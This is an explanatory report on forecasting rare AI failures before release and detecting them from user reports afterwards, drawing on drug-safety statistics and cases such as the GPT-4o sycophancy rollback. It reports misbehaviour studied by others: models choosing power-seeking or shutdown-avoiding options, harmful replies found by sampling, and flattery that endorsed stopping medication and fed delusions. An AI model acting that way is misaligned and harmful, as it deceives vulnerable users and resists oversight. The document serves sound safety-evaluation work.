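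Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies per prompt and checked each for a key term. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

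The misaligned actions in the table came from multiple-choice questions about topics like gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the model's standing instructions and forecast how often it would choose the bad option. They acknowledge that a model's answers may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

The researchers' forecasts cover at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, so a thousand test prompts support a forecast for about a million. At that ratio, forecasting a day of a billion conversations would take about a million test prompts. The researchers think the forecasts could extend further, but did not check because generating millions or billions of prompts would cost too much.

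The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. This is a reasonable approximation if testers sample recent conversations and usage stays the same. The assumption fails when people adapt, for instance by improving a jailbreak after the model refuses it.

### When the line misses a rare kind of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that with ten points and realistic sample sizes, the Gumbel-tail forecast overestimates the highest score on average, which is the safer mistake. The forecast can be far too low if a rare kind of prompt is especially dangerous and no such prompt appears in the test set.

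In their experiment with a simulated grid, about 0.15% of the tasks were dangerous layouts full of traps. At that rate, a test set of 100 tasks has an 86% chance of containing none of these layouts, while a deployment of 2,000 tasks has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If all 100 test tasks are safe, a line fitted to their results provides no information about the traps.

The researchers address this by training the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split the tasks into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast results on the deployment set from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. Models can learn to reduce the error by doing worse on easy tasks, so the researchers block changes that would raise a task's risk. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error for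 the riskiest prompt fell about 60-fold, compared with less than 20-fold under ordinary safety training on the same prompts.

The evaluation used passwords that the model had not seen in training, but the training prompts included the same rare type of attack. A developer would therefore have to know about a dangerous type of prompt before using this remedy against it. The experiments were also small, and most used a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The WildChat analysis is another reason for caution, because the shape of the tail varied greatly with the measure and the number of conversations used.

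### Estimating the rate for one prompt

The Gumbel-tail method needs good estimates of elicitation probabilities, and ordinary sampling is slow when they are small. *Importance sampling* is faster. Testers sample from a less safe version of the model, which misbehaves often, and then correct for the difference. Each harmful reply x receives the weight

w(x) = (probability of x from the original model) / (probability of x from the unsafe version)

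and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of replies. Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful replies in 500 attempts, and the original model is on average 1/5,000 as likely to write them. The estimated rate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would have had only a 5% chance of producing even one harmful reply.

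Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the unsafe version by *activation steering*, adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few replies with enormous weights can dominate the estimate, so the researchers keep the two close by mixing them or switching back to the original partway through a reply. Their method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

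Their tests also show how much testers can miss by checking only one reply per prompt. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

Small changes in wording also affected the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. One request to the model Phi-4 had less than a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, but one rewording of it had a 19% chance. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

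Angell and colleagues partly address this by estimating the risk of many prompts and forecasting the riskiest among unseen ones. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70% with good accuracy, but that extrapolates little more than twofold. Their method also requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on single replies from fairly small models that do not write out their reasoning first.

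Pernice and Aranguri report a further reduction in the number of rollouts (sampled replies) needed in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They also use an unsafe version of the model, in their case the small Qwen 3 4B, but blend it with the original in different proportions. They find that the logarithm of the rate at which the blends comply with a harmful request falls in a roughly straight line as the original's share rises. If a blend with 50% of the original complies 10% of the time and one with 70% complies 1% of the time, extending the line gives a rate of about 1 in 3,200 for the original alone.

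The 30-fold figure describes how well the method sorts prompts, not how accurately it estimates rates. The researchers took prompts that produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts and tried to separate those that would produce at least one in 100,000 from those that would not. Ordinary sampling needed up to 30 times as many replies to sort them as well as their method did. The method also beat importance sampling, but they tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and no theory guarantees the straight line. A developer could use such a method to decide which prompts to test further, but should be more cautious about trusting the rate it gives.

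All these shortcuts can miss a failure that the unsafe version does not share. Removing a model's tendency to refuse, for example, makes it more likely to answer dangerous requests but not necessarily more likely to invent a search result. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that some methods also need examples of the failure to build the unsafe version, and those examples may themselves be rare. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort toward half-written replies that seem more likely to end in the failure.

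### Estimating a rate over artificial prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method for the many outside testers who can see only a model's replies. It uses a small language model to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts. Testers send 1,000 of these prompts to the target model, keep the 10% that produced the most extreme replies, and generate variations of them whose replies are at least as extreme. They repeat this until enough replies pass a chosen threshold, then multiply the proportions from each round to estimate how rare such replies are.

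In one test, the researchers looked for replies of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. After three rounds of keeping the top tenth, 23.3% of the replies were that long. The estimated rate was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. The test used 3,700 replies, while ordinary sampling would need almost 13,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one that long.

RareTrap estimates a rate across prompts, as a replay does, but its prompts are artificial. Switching surrogates changed some estimates more than 50-fold, and the researchers state that their figures do not show how often the behavior occurs in real use. They tested only overlong and repetitive replies, which a program can measure. Applying the method to dangerous advice would require a grader that can score how close a harmless reply came to being harmful.

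### Which forecast answers which question

| Method | What it estimates | Prompts it applies to | What testers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (Williams and colleagues) | Rate across all replies | Recent real conversations | The developer's logs |
| WildChat replay (Sheahan and Carroll) | Rate across all replies | Public chats from 2023–24 | Access to the model |
| Gumbel-tail fit (Anthropic) | Riskiest prompt among n, and measures derived from the same fit | Prompts like those tested | Token probabilities or many replies per prompt |
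| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Rate for one prompt | That exact prompt | The model's internal workings |
| Blending with an unsafe version (Pernice and Aranguri) | Rate for one prompt | That exact prompt | An unsafe version and token probabilities |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Rate across all prompts | Artificial prompts | Replies only |

In the formulas for waiting time and harm, p must be the failure rate across real conversations. This rate is the average elicitation probability, with each prompt weighted by how often people use it. At a billion conversations a day, a prompt that elicits the failure 10% of the time but appears in only one in a billion conversations causes harm about once every ten days. A failure with a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring in any conversation causes harm about 100 times a day, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

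The riskiest prompt matters more when people attack the model deliberately. Someone who finds a prompt that works once in 2,400 attempts has a 95% chance of success after about 7,000 tries, which a program can make automatically. For a harm that would be catastrophic even once, the riskiest prompt's success rate may be the most important thing to forecast.

Combining the methods could give a better estimate of p for behaviors too rare to appear in a replay. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehavior is likely, then correcting for the skewed sample. Estimating elicitation probabilities within replayed conversations could also help. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is risky, and the new model misbehaves in one in 1,000 of those, for an overall rate of 1 in 10 million. A plain replay of 100,000 conversations has a 1% chance of including the misbehavior,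 but it would include about ten risky conversations, and importance sampling could then measure the risk in each.

Doing this for all 100,000 conversations, at 500 replies each, would take 50 million replies, more than the 30 million that a plain replay needs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior once. The combination saves work only if testers can quickly set aside conversations that show no sign of risk, as Anthropic proposes for its own method. The sample must also include the risky kind of conversation. A situation that arises once in 10 million conversations will almost certainly be absent from a sample of 100,000, so testers would miss the behavior even if the model misbehaves every time the situation arises.

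## How can scattered reports be turned into a statistical signal?

When a forecast misses a failure, the developer has to find it after release, often from complaints. The examples so far used five records as the point at which someone notices a pattern, but the right number depends on what else people report. Five complaints about dangerous dosing advice would be alarming among 100 reports on a new model but unremarkable among a million. Drug regulators can only estimate how many people took a drug, so they use disproportionality analysis, which compares a product's reports with reports on other products rather than with the amount of use.

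### The two-by-two table

Suppose a company labels each user report about its chat assistant with the model version and the kind of problem. In this invented example, 40 of the 2,000 reports on the new version describe the assistant encouraging a delusion, compared with 100 of the 20,000 reports on other versions.

| | Mentions the behavior | Mentions only other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
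| New version | a = 40 | b = 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Other versions | c = 100 | d = 19,900 | 20,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the behavior's share of the new version's reports by its share of the others':

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 2% / 0.5% = 4

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d)/(b × c) = 4.06

The two are nearly equal when the behavior makes up a small part of all reports. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of severe muscle breakdown, gives the usual formula for the ROR's 95% confidence interval:

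exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

In the example, the interval runs from 2.8 to 5.9. Its width depends mostly on the smallest of the four counts, which here is the 40 mentions on the new version.

The *information component* (IC) compares the observed number of mentions with the number expected if version and behavior were unrelated. The new version has 2,000 of the 22,000 reports, so it would be expected to have the same fraction of the 140 mentions, or 12.7. It has 40, 3.1 times as many. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, 1.65. An IC of zero means the count is as expected, and each additional point means the ratio doubles.

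All these ratios are unstable when the expected count is tiny. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, give the example of a single report where only 0.01 was expected, a ratio of 100. Bayesian methods pull such ratios toward 1 by starting from a prior. With the simple prior in their example, the estimate becomes

(observed + 0.5)/(expected + 0.5) = 1.5/0.51 = 2.9

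The same prior lowers the estimate for the new chat version only slightly, from 3.14 to 3.06, because 40 reports are much stronger evidence than one.

In 1999, the statistician William DuMouchel proposed estimating the prior from the database itself. His model assumes that most product-harm pairs have a true ratio near 1, while a smaller group has higher ratios. It estimates the size and spread of both groups from all the counts, then uses these estimates to adjust each pair's ratio. The resulting score is the *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM).

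Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual alarm thresholds.

| Measure | Usual threshold | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 4.0, with chi-squared of 62 and 40 reports |
| ROR | Lower end of 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 reports | 2.8 |
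| IC | Lower end of 95% interval above 0 | About 1.1 |
| EBGM | Lower end of 90% interval at least 2 | About 2.3 with the simple prior |

Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to a 5% risk of a false alarm. The example's EBGM entry is only a rough guide because the real score depends on the rest of the database. *Mining for Adverse Drug Events with Formal Concept Analysis* (Estacio-Moreno, Toussaint and Bousquet, 2008) reports that the British medicines regulator uses nearly the same PRR rule. Analysts can choose stricter limits, as in the muscle-breakdown study, which required more than 100 reports per drug.

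### What user growth does to the ratio

A version with more users receives more reports of every kind. If r is the chance that a conversation leads to any report at all, a version with u users receives about u × q × r reports a day, of which u × q × p × s mention the behavior. The behavior's share of the reports is therefore

ps/r

and the number of users cancels out. A tenfold increase in users produces ten times as many complaints but leaves the PRR at 4. A general change in people's willingness to report also cancels out if it affects all harms equally. *Retrofitting Vector Representations of Adverse Event Reporting Data to Structured Knowledge* (2020) counts this as an advantage over dividing a drug's reports by its prescriptions.

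The estimate becomes more precise as reports on the new version accumulate. The ROR's interval is 1.5 to 11.1 with 4 mentions in the first 200 reports, 2.8 to 5.9 with 40 in 2,000, and 3.3 to 5.1 with 400 in 20,000. Further reports on the new version barely narrow the interval, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 100 mentions on other versions.

The next table shows when the ROR would cross its threshold, assuming that every 10 million users send 20 reports a day and that the counts match their averages.

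| True PRR | Mentions needed | Reports on the new version | Days with 10 million users | Days with 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 150 | 8 | Less than 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 900 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 31 | 4,100 | 207 | 21 |
| 1.25 | 330 | 53,000 | 2,600 | 260 |

If the developer replaces the version after 70 days, a product with 10 million users would usually reveal a doubling before the replacement, but not a 50% increase. With 100 million users, it would reveal both.

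As with the first record, having more users brings the alarm sooner but doesn't reduce the harm done before it. If people report one occurrence in 1,000, nine reports represent about 9,000 occurrences, however many users the product has.

### How well the measures find known drug harms

Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, tested the IC on 69 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016. Of the 2,337 harms later added to the drugs' labels, the IC would have flagged 50.1% before the label changed.

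The IC also raised alarms for about a quarter of the drug-event pairs that the researchers treated as harmless. Because harmless pairs far outnumbered harmful ones, only 16.1% of the alarms were correct. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since some pairs counted as harmless could be real reactions not yet added to a drug label.

Another test measured how well the scores separate real side effects from other drug-event pairs. A score that always ranks real side effects above the other pairs would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5. In *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm*, the IC got 0.67 and the EBGM 0.66 on 1,148 pairs, and 0.62 and 0.60 on a separate benchmark of 158 pairs.

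The choice among the four measures seems to matter less than the threshold. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that the European research project PROTECT compared the measures and concluded that users could choose mainly by convenience. The threshold should depend on how early staff need an alarm and how many they have time to investigate.

Those investigations often don't happen, at least in public. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) collected 56 suspected new reactions, involving 24 drugs, that researchers had published after disproportionality analyses. They searched for later studies that tested these reactions and found none that confirmed one. For miscarriage with antiviral drugs, a later study had found no link between the drugs and poor birth outcomes. The other reactions may or may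 not be real. Loke and colleagues note that anyone can produce such results within seconds using free data and an online calculator, while a proper follow-up study takes far more work.

A chat assistant's developer can investigate with less effort by reading and replaying the reported conversations. Six alarms for each real flaw might therefore be acceptable, especially if most of the false ones take an hour each to dismiss.

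A PRR of 4 means that a behavior makes up four times as large a share of one system's reports as of the comparison reports, but the risk to users may be more or less than four times as high. Loke and colleagues describe a comparison of 125 suspected effects of six drugs, in which reporting ratios correlated only weakly with the results of systematic reviews of clinical evidence. Another comparison found a significant correlation, but it covered only 15 reactions, all so well established that regulators had already acted on them. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore advise against using these ratios to rank drugs by safety, and the same caution applies to ranking chat assistants.

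### How the ratio can mislead

Publicity can create a signal where there is no extra risk. Suppose the new version is no worse than the others, so that only 10 of its 2,000 reports describe it encouraging delusions. A newspaper covers one such case, and 30 users report conversations they would otherwise have ignored. The count is now 40 of 2,030, and the PRR is 3.9, almost the same as in the original example.

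Drug researchers use the term *notoriety bias* for the rise in reports that follows publicity about a side effect. Cutroneo and colleagues note that it can spread to similar products, as when the withdrawal of the cholesterol drug cerivastatin drew attention to muscle breakdown with other statins. They suggest calculating the ratio separately for the periods before and after the publicity. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* adds that duplicates can inflate the count, because patients, doctors and manufacturers may all report the same case. A widely shared screenshot of one bad AI answer could likewise produce hundreds of reports, so analysts need to remove duplicates before counting.

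A common complaint can hide a rarer one, an effect called **masking**. Suppose users dislike the new version's tone and send another 6,000 reports about it. The 40 reports of encouraged delusions now make up 0.5% of 8,000 reports, and the PRR falls from 4 to 1 even though the behavior is as common as before. The analyst can recover the signal by removing the complaints about tone from both rows.

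The comparison group can also hide a signal. If one older version was known for encouraging delusions and contributed another 400 reports of it, the comparison group would have 500 mentions in 20,400 reports. The new version's PRR would then be 0.8, making it look slightly better than normal.

*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* tested for masking because one drug, methylphenidate, accounted for 51.3% of the reports in its comparison pool. The researchers repeated the analysis against reports on all children's medicines, and methylphenidate still showed no strong signal, so they concluded that masking did not explain the result. They note that serious masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. A single AI company's reports may be more vulnerable to it, because most of them concern a few model versions.

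**Inconsistent labels can hide a real signal or create a false one.** Users may describe the same problem as "flattery", "agreeing with everything" or "feeding my brother's delusions". If staff file the first four reports under four different labels, no label reaches the minimum of three reports. Labels that change over time are worse. If the company adds "encouraged a delusion" to its complaint form on the day it releases the new version, hardly any older reports will have that label, and the PRR will be very high.

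The standard dictionary used to code drug reports can place similar conditions far apart, such as swelling of the eyelid and swelling around the eye. Haguinet and colleagues therefore supplemented the evidence for each term with evidence from other terms, weighted by how similar their meanings are. This raised the share of harms detected before they were added to drug labels from 50.1% to 57.0%, and detected them about five months sooner on average. For one drug, it identified mouth ulcers about two and a half years before the standard IC did. It also produced more false alarms, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 16.1% to 14.5%. Pooling terms by the dictionary's broad categories was less accurate on every measure than weighting by similarity. A developer could try similarity weighting on user complaints, using a language model to compare their meanings.

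**Different users and features.** Patients with diabetes have a higher risk of pancreatitis, so a diabetes drug may appear to cause it. A version of an AI assistant that attracts many people seeking companionship will likewise receive more reports of emotional dependence, even if it handles such conversations no worse than other versions. A related error occurs when products are used together. Estacio-Moreno and colleagues found that an older analysis linked the ulcer drug sucralfate to low platelet counts, but every patient in those cases was also taking the blood thinner heparin. If most people who use an assistant's voice mode also turn on its memory, a memory fault could appear to come from voice mode.

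Disproportionality analysis cannot detect a flaw that every version shares, however much harm it does. If 2% of reports on the new version describe it encouraging delusions, and the share is the same for all the other versions, the PRR is 1. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the same problem with cancer drugs. A drug's damage to the heart may stand out against the whole database but disappear when the comparison includes only other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. They recommend starting with the widest comparison and using narrower ones as a check.

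For a chat assistant, the wider comparison would be with other companies' products, or with reports on different kinds of software. Even that comparison may miss a flaw, because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, and the models may share it. Finding a flaw common to all of them requires counting how often it occurs in conversations and deciding whether that rate is acceptable.

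### Has anyone tried this on chatbot reports?

There seems to be no published disproportionality analysis of user reports about chat assistants, though developers may run such analyses privately on the complaints they receive. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage, and notes that studying them as a group requires shared categories and a common reporting system.

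Public collections of AI incidents are a poor substitute, because one entry may describe one person or a whole population. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched one such collection for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Some entries described individual cases, three described safety tests, and others were broad accounts, including one based on a company's statement about its users. A two-by-two table needs enough entries for each product, and each entry has to count as one report.

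### Why daily checks cause false alarms

The thresholds above suit a single check of the data. A company that wants an early warning will check every day, and each check could produce a false alarm. If each has a 5% risk of doing so, ten evenly spaced checks of accumulating data have a combined risk of about 19%, and 50 have about 32%. The combined risk grows more slowly than it would if the checks were independent, because each check reuses most of the earlier data, but it approaches 100% if the checks never stop.

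Checking many harms at once also produces more false alarms. The lower end of a 95% interval is above 1 by chance about 2.5% of the time, so a company that tracks 1,000 kinds of complaint would expect about 25 false alarms from one check. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug studies, most of which did not properly account for this.

**Wald's test.** During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test*, which remains valid when someone checks after every observation. It compares how well two explanations fit the data. Suppose 0.5% of reports normally mention the behavior, and the company wants to detect an increase to 2%. The test works as follows:

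1. Start with a score of 1.
2. When a report mentions the behavior, multiply the score by 2%/0.5%, or 4.
3. When a report does not, multiply it by 98%/99.5%, or about 0.985.
4. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the rate is still 0.5%, the chance that the score reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the company keeps checking. The alarm would sound after three mentions in the first 79 reports, four in the first 171 or five in the first 264. Wald's full test also has a lower limit, where the investigator stops and accepts that nothing has changed.

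The test's weakness is that the company must choose in advance how large an increase to look for. If the true rate is 1%, twice the normal level, the logarithm of the score falls slightly on average, so the score would tend to move away from the alarm level and the test might never detect the problem.

**MaxSPRT.** Martin Kulldorff and colleagues designed the *maximized sequential probability ratio test* for drug and vaccine safety, and researchers have used it to monitor new vaccines in health records. It does not require a guess about the size of the increase. At each check, it uses whichever increase best fits the data. If c reports have mentioned the behavior and E were expected, with c above E, the logarithm of the score is

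c × ln(c/E) − (c − E)

Choosing the best-fitting increase every time makes an alarm more likely, so the threshold has to be higher. The threshold also depends on how long monitoring will last. If the company plans to stop when ten mentions would normally have occurred, a 5% overall risk of a false alarm requires a threshold of about 3.47. If it has seen 12 mentions when five were expected, the formula gives 3.51, just enough for an alarm. Ten mentions would have been enough if the company had planned a single check at that point instead of checking continuously.

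The calculation treats E as known. A developer with years of labeled complaints may have a good estimate of E, but it won't have one for a new kind of complaint.

An **e-value** measures evidence much like winnings from a bet. Someone starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will mention the behavior, at odds that are fair if nothing is wrong. In that case, the bettor's money should not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach $20, either the bettor was lucky or something is wrong.

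The score in Wald's test is one such bet, with fixed stakes. Newer methods change the stakes as reports arrive, so they can adapt to an increase of unknown size. Unlike MaxSPRT, they don't need a planned end date, which suits a product that may stay in use indefinitely.

### Finding the group that reports too often

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) use sequential tests to find groups of people that a system harms more than others, from voluntary reports alone. They compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. If women over 65 are 10% of a lender's applicants but send 30% of the complaints, they are overrepresented by a factor of 3.

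Formally, let μ⁰ be a group's share of the users and μ its share of the reports. The test asks whether

μ > β × μ⁰

where β is a factor chosen in advance. The test runs for all groups at once, and any person may belong to several.

Overrepresentation may mean more harm or only more complaining, so Dai and colleagues add an assumption about reporting. They define a group's *report-to-incidence ratio* as its rate of reports divided by its rate of actual harm. If this ratio is at most b times the average for all users, then

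relative risk ≥ β/b

where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The reason is that overrepresentation among reports equals the relative risk multiplied by how readily the group reports compared with the average. Dividing by the largest plausible value of the second factor leaves a minimum for the first. In their example, no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average, and a test shows that one group is overrepresented by at least 1.75. Its risk is then at least 1.4 times the average.

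They also show how to estimate the absolute rate of harm, but this requires stronger assumptions. The analyst needs to know how often people in the group report when they have been harmed and when they have not, both relative to the average reporting rate. The analyst cannot get those figures from report data alone.

The main test bets, for each group, that its share of reports exceeds the limit. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the limit is 20% of reports. With a stake of one half, each report from the group multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2), or 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.9. If the group sends 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. If it sends 40%, the money grows on average.

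To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 10% with 29 groups, the money must reach 29/0.1, or $290, instead of $10. At the growth rate in this example, that takes about 80 reports. Testing more groups requires few extra reports, because the money grows exponentially and the number of reports needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the target.

The researchers compare this with two tests that count each group's reports and raise an alarm when the count is far enough above the limit. One has an exact guarantee against false alarms. The other relies on an approximation that holds only for large numbers of reports, so it uses a narrower margin and usually raises an alarm sooner.

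### How few reports the tests needed

The first trial used real reports from the American vaccine database that mentioned myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. Dai and colleagues divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and ran the tests on the reports in their original order. The table shows how many reports had arrived when each test identified a group, with β set to 2, and the date in 2021 when this happened.

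| Test | Males aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Count, approximate | 34 (February 22) | 256 (May 10) |
| Count, exact guarantee | 69 (March 28) | 530 (May 30) |
| Betting | 61 (March 23) | 241 (May 8) |

Doctors now recognize young men as the group at highest risk. Later studies established this retrospectively, whereas the betting test would have identified men aged 18 to 29 from 61 reports. It would have identified boys later, partly because regulators did not authorize the vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May.

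The speed depends on knowing which harm to look for. The researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight, although they suggest that doctors' case reports in early 2021 could have prompted the same choice. They also had to estimate how many young men had received the vaccine by multiplying the share of vaccinated people in that age group by the share who were male. The test also doesn't subtract the myocarditis cases that each group would have had without a vaccine. The researchers set β to 2 on the assumption that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. When they set β to 3, the betting test still identified men aged 18 to 29 after 80 reports.

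The second trial used records of 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large American lenders in 2019. The harm was refusal of a loan to someone whose debts were low compared with their income. No database of complaints existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated one in three ways. In the most helpful, refused applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. In another everyone refused a loan complained, and in the least helpful those with the weakest finances were the most likely to. There were 115 groups defined by age, sex and race, and the researchers ran each test on 100 random orderings of the complaints. These are the average results for the betting test:

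| Who complains most | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the group found | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found the groups at higher actual risk even when people outside those groups reported the most. But it needed many more reports than it did for the vaccine, because the groups were smaller and the differences between them were narrower. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed by a factor of 11 to 26. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it, which their method allows without adding false alarms.

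The faster, approximate count needed only 60 to 85 reports at β = 1.2, but it was less reliable. At β = 1.6, when applicants with weak finances complained most, the groups it found first had an average relative risk of 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else.

These results also show how easily the reporting assumption can fail. In the least helpful simulation, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average (b = 2.7). With β = 1.8, the formula then guarantees only a relative risk of at least 0.67, which doesn't show that the group suffers extra harm. An analyst working from real complaints would not know that b was so high.

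### Applying the group test to a chat assistant

A developer could treat the users of a new version as a group. Suppose the new version handles 10% of all conversations but accounts for 40 of the 140 reports of encouraged delusions, or 29%. Suppose also that a sequential test shows the version is overrepresented in these reports by a factor of at least 2, and that its users are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report such behavior when they see it. Then the behavior is at least 1.6 times as common in the new version's conversations as it is on average.

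This comparison uses the number of conversations, so another 6,000 complaints about the new version's tone would not affect it, although they would keep the same problem from showing up in the PRR. A newspaper story about the new version could still distort the comparison by making that version's users more likely to report.

The developer could also compare languages, age groups or people who have very long conversations. When two groups are overrepresented in the reports by the same factor, these tests find the larger one sooner. A flaw in a language used in 1% of conversations could therefore take many more reports to detect than an equally serious flaw in English. The developer could avoid the comparison with English by testing that language separately against earlier versions, but its few speakers would still send few reports.

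## How long has detection taken in practice, and what caused the delay?

Few AI failures have public dates for all four moments, from first occurrence to response, and most of those that do were far more common than one in a million. Developers can describe only the problems they caught, so these cases probably understate the usual delay. In the table, the start is the date of the change that caused the problem, except for delusions and emotional dependence, where it is the date of the release after which related posts began to rise.

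| Case | Start | Pattern recognized | Main response | Start to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery after a GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | Rollback begun April 28 | 4 days |
| Forgetfulness in Claude Code | March 26, 2026 | Not published | Fix on April 10 | 15 days |
| Misrouted requests to Claude | August 5, 2025 | Late August 2025 | Fix on September 4 | 30 days |
| Goblin metaphors in ChatGPT | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | Personality setting withdrawn in March 2026 | About 4 months |
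| Delusions and emotional dependence among ChatGPT users | May 2024 | Between August 2024 and spring 2025 | Model changes in October 2025 | About 17 months |

### A flaw that users could see at once

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of the fastest case. The company began sending an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to users on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model had become too *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when that could hurt them. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

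Detection therefore took three days. The response delay, D, was less than a day for the partial remedy and about two days for the full one. ChatGPT was already handling about a billion prompts a day the previous December, so users probably sent several billion before the old version was back, though some went to other models. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users posted. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication, and in another it insisted, after an hour's conversation, that the user was a messenger from God.

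Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the news traveled quickly because the flaw seemed to affect everyone, whatever they used ChatGPT for, and produced funny or shocking screenshots. Likes and reposts on X served as a rough count of how many people had seen the same thing. Screenshots are less likely to reveal a flaw that affects only a few people or takes weeks of conversation to develop.

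Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its other tests looked good. It also ran a trial with a small number of users, who liked the new version, and it released the update largely on that basis. The trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery, so the sycophancy counted in the update's favor. Adding more users would almost certainly not have exposed it as a flaw.

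The same kind of feedback probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and it believes this and other changes weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

### A harm that users mistook for help

Restoring the old version removed only what the update had added. In March 2025, a month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The senders described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. A count of complaints would have missed these emails because they read like praise.

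The newspaper later identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Because these are only the cases journalists could find, they can't be used to estimate how often such crises occur or how many would have happened anyway.

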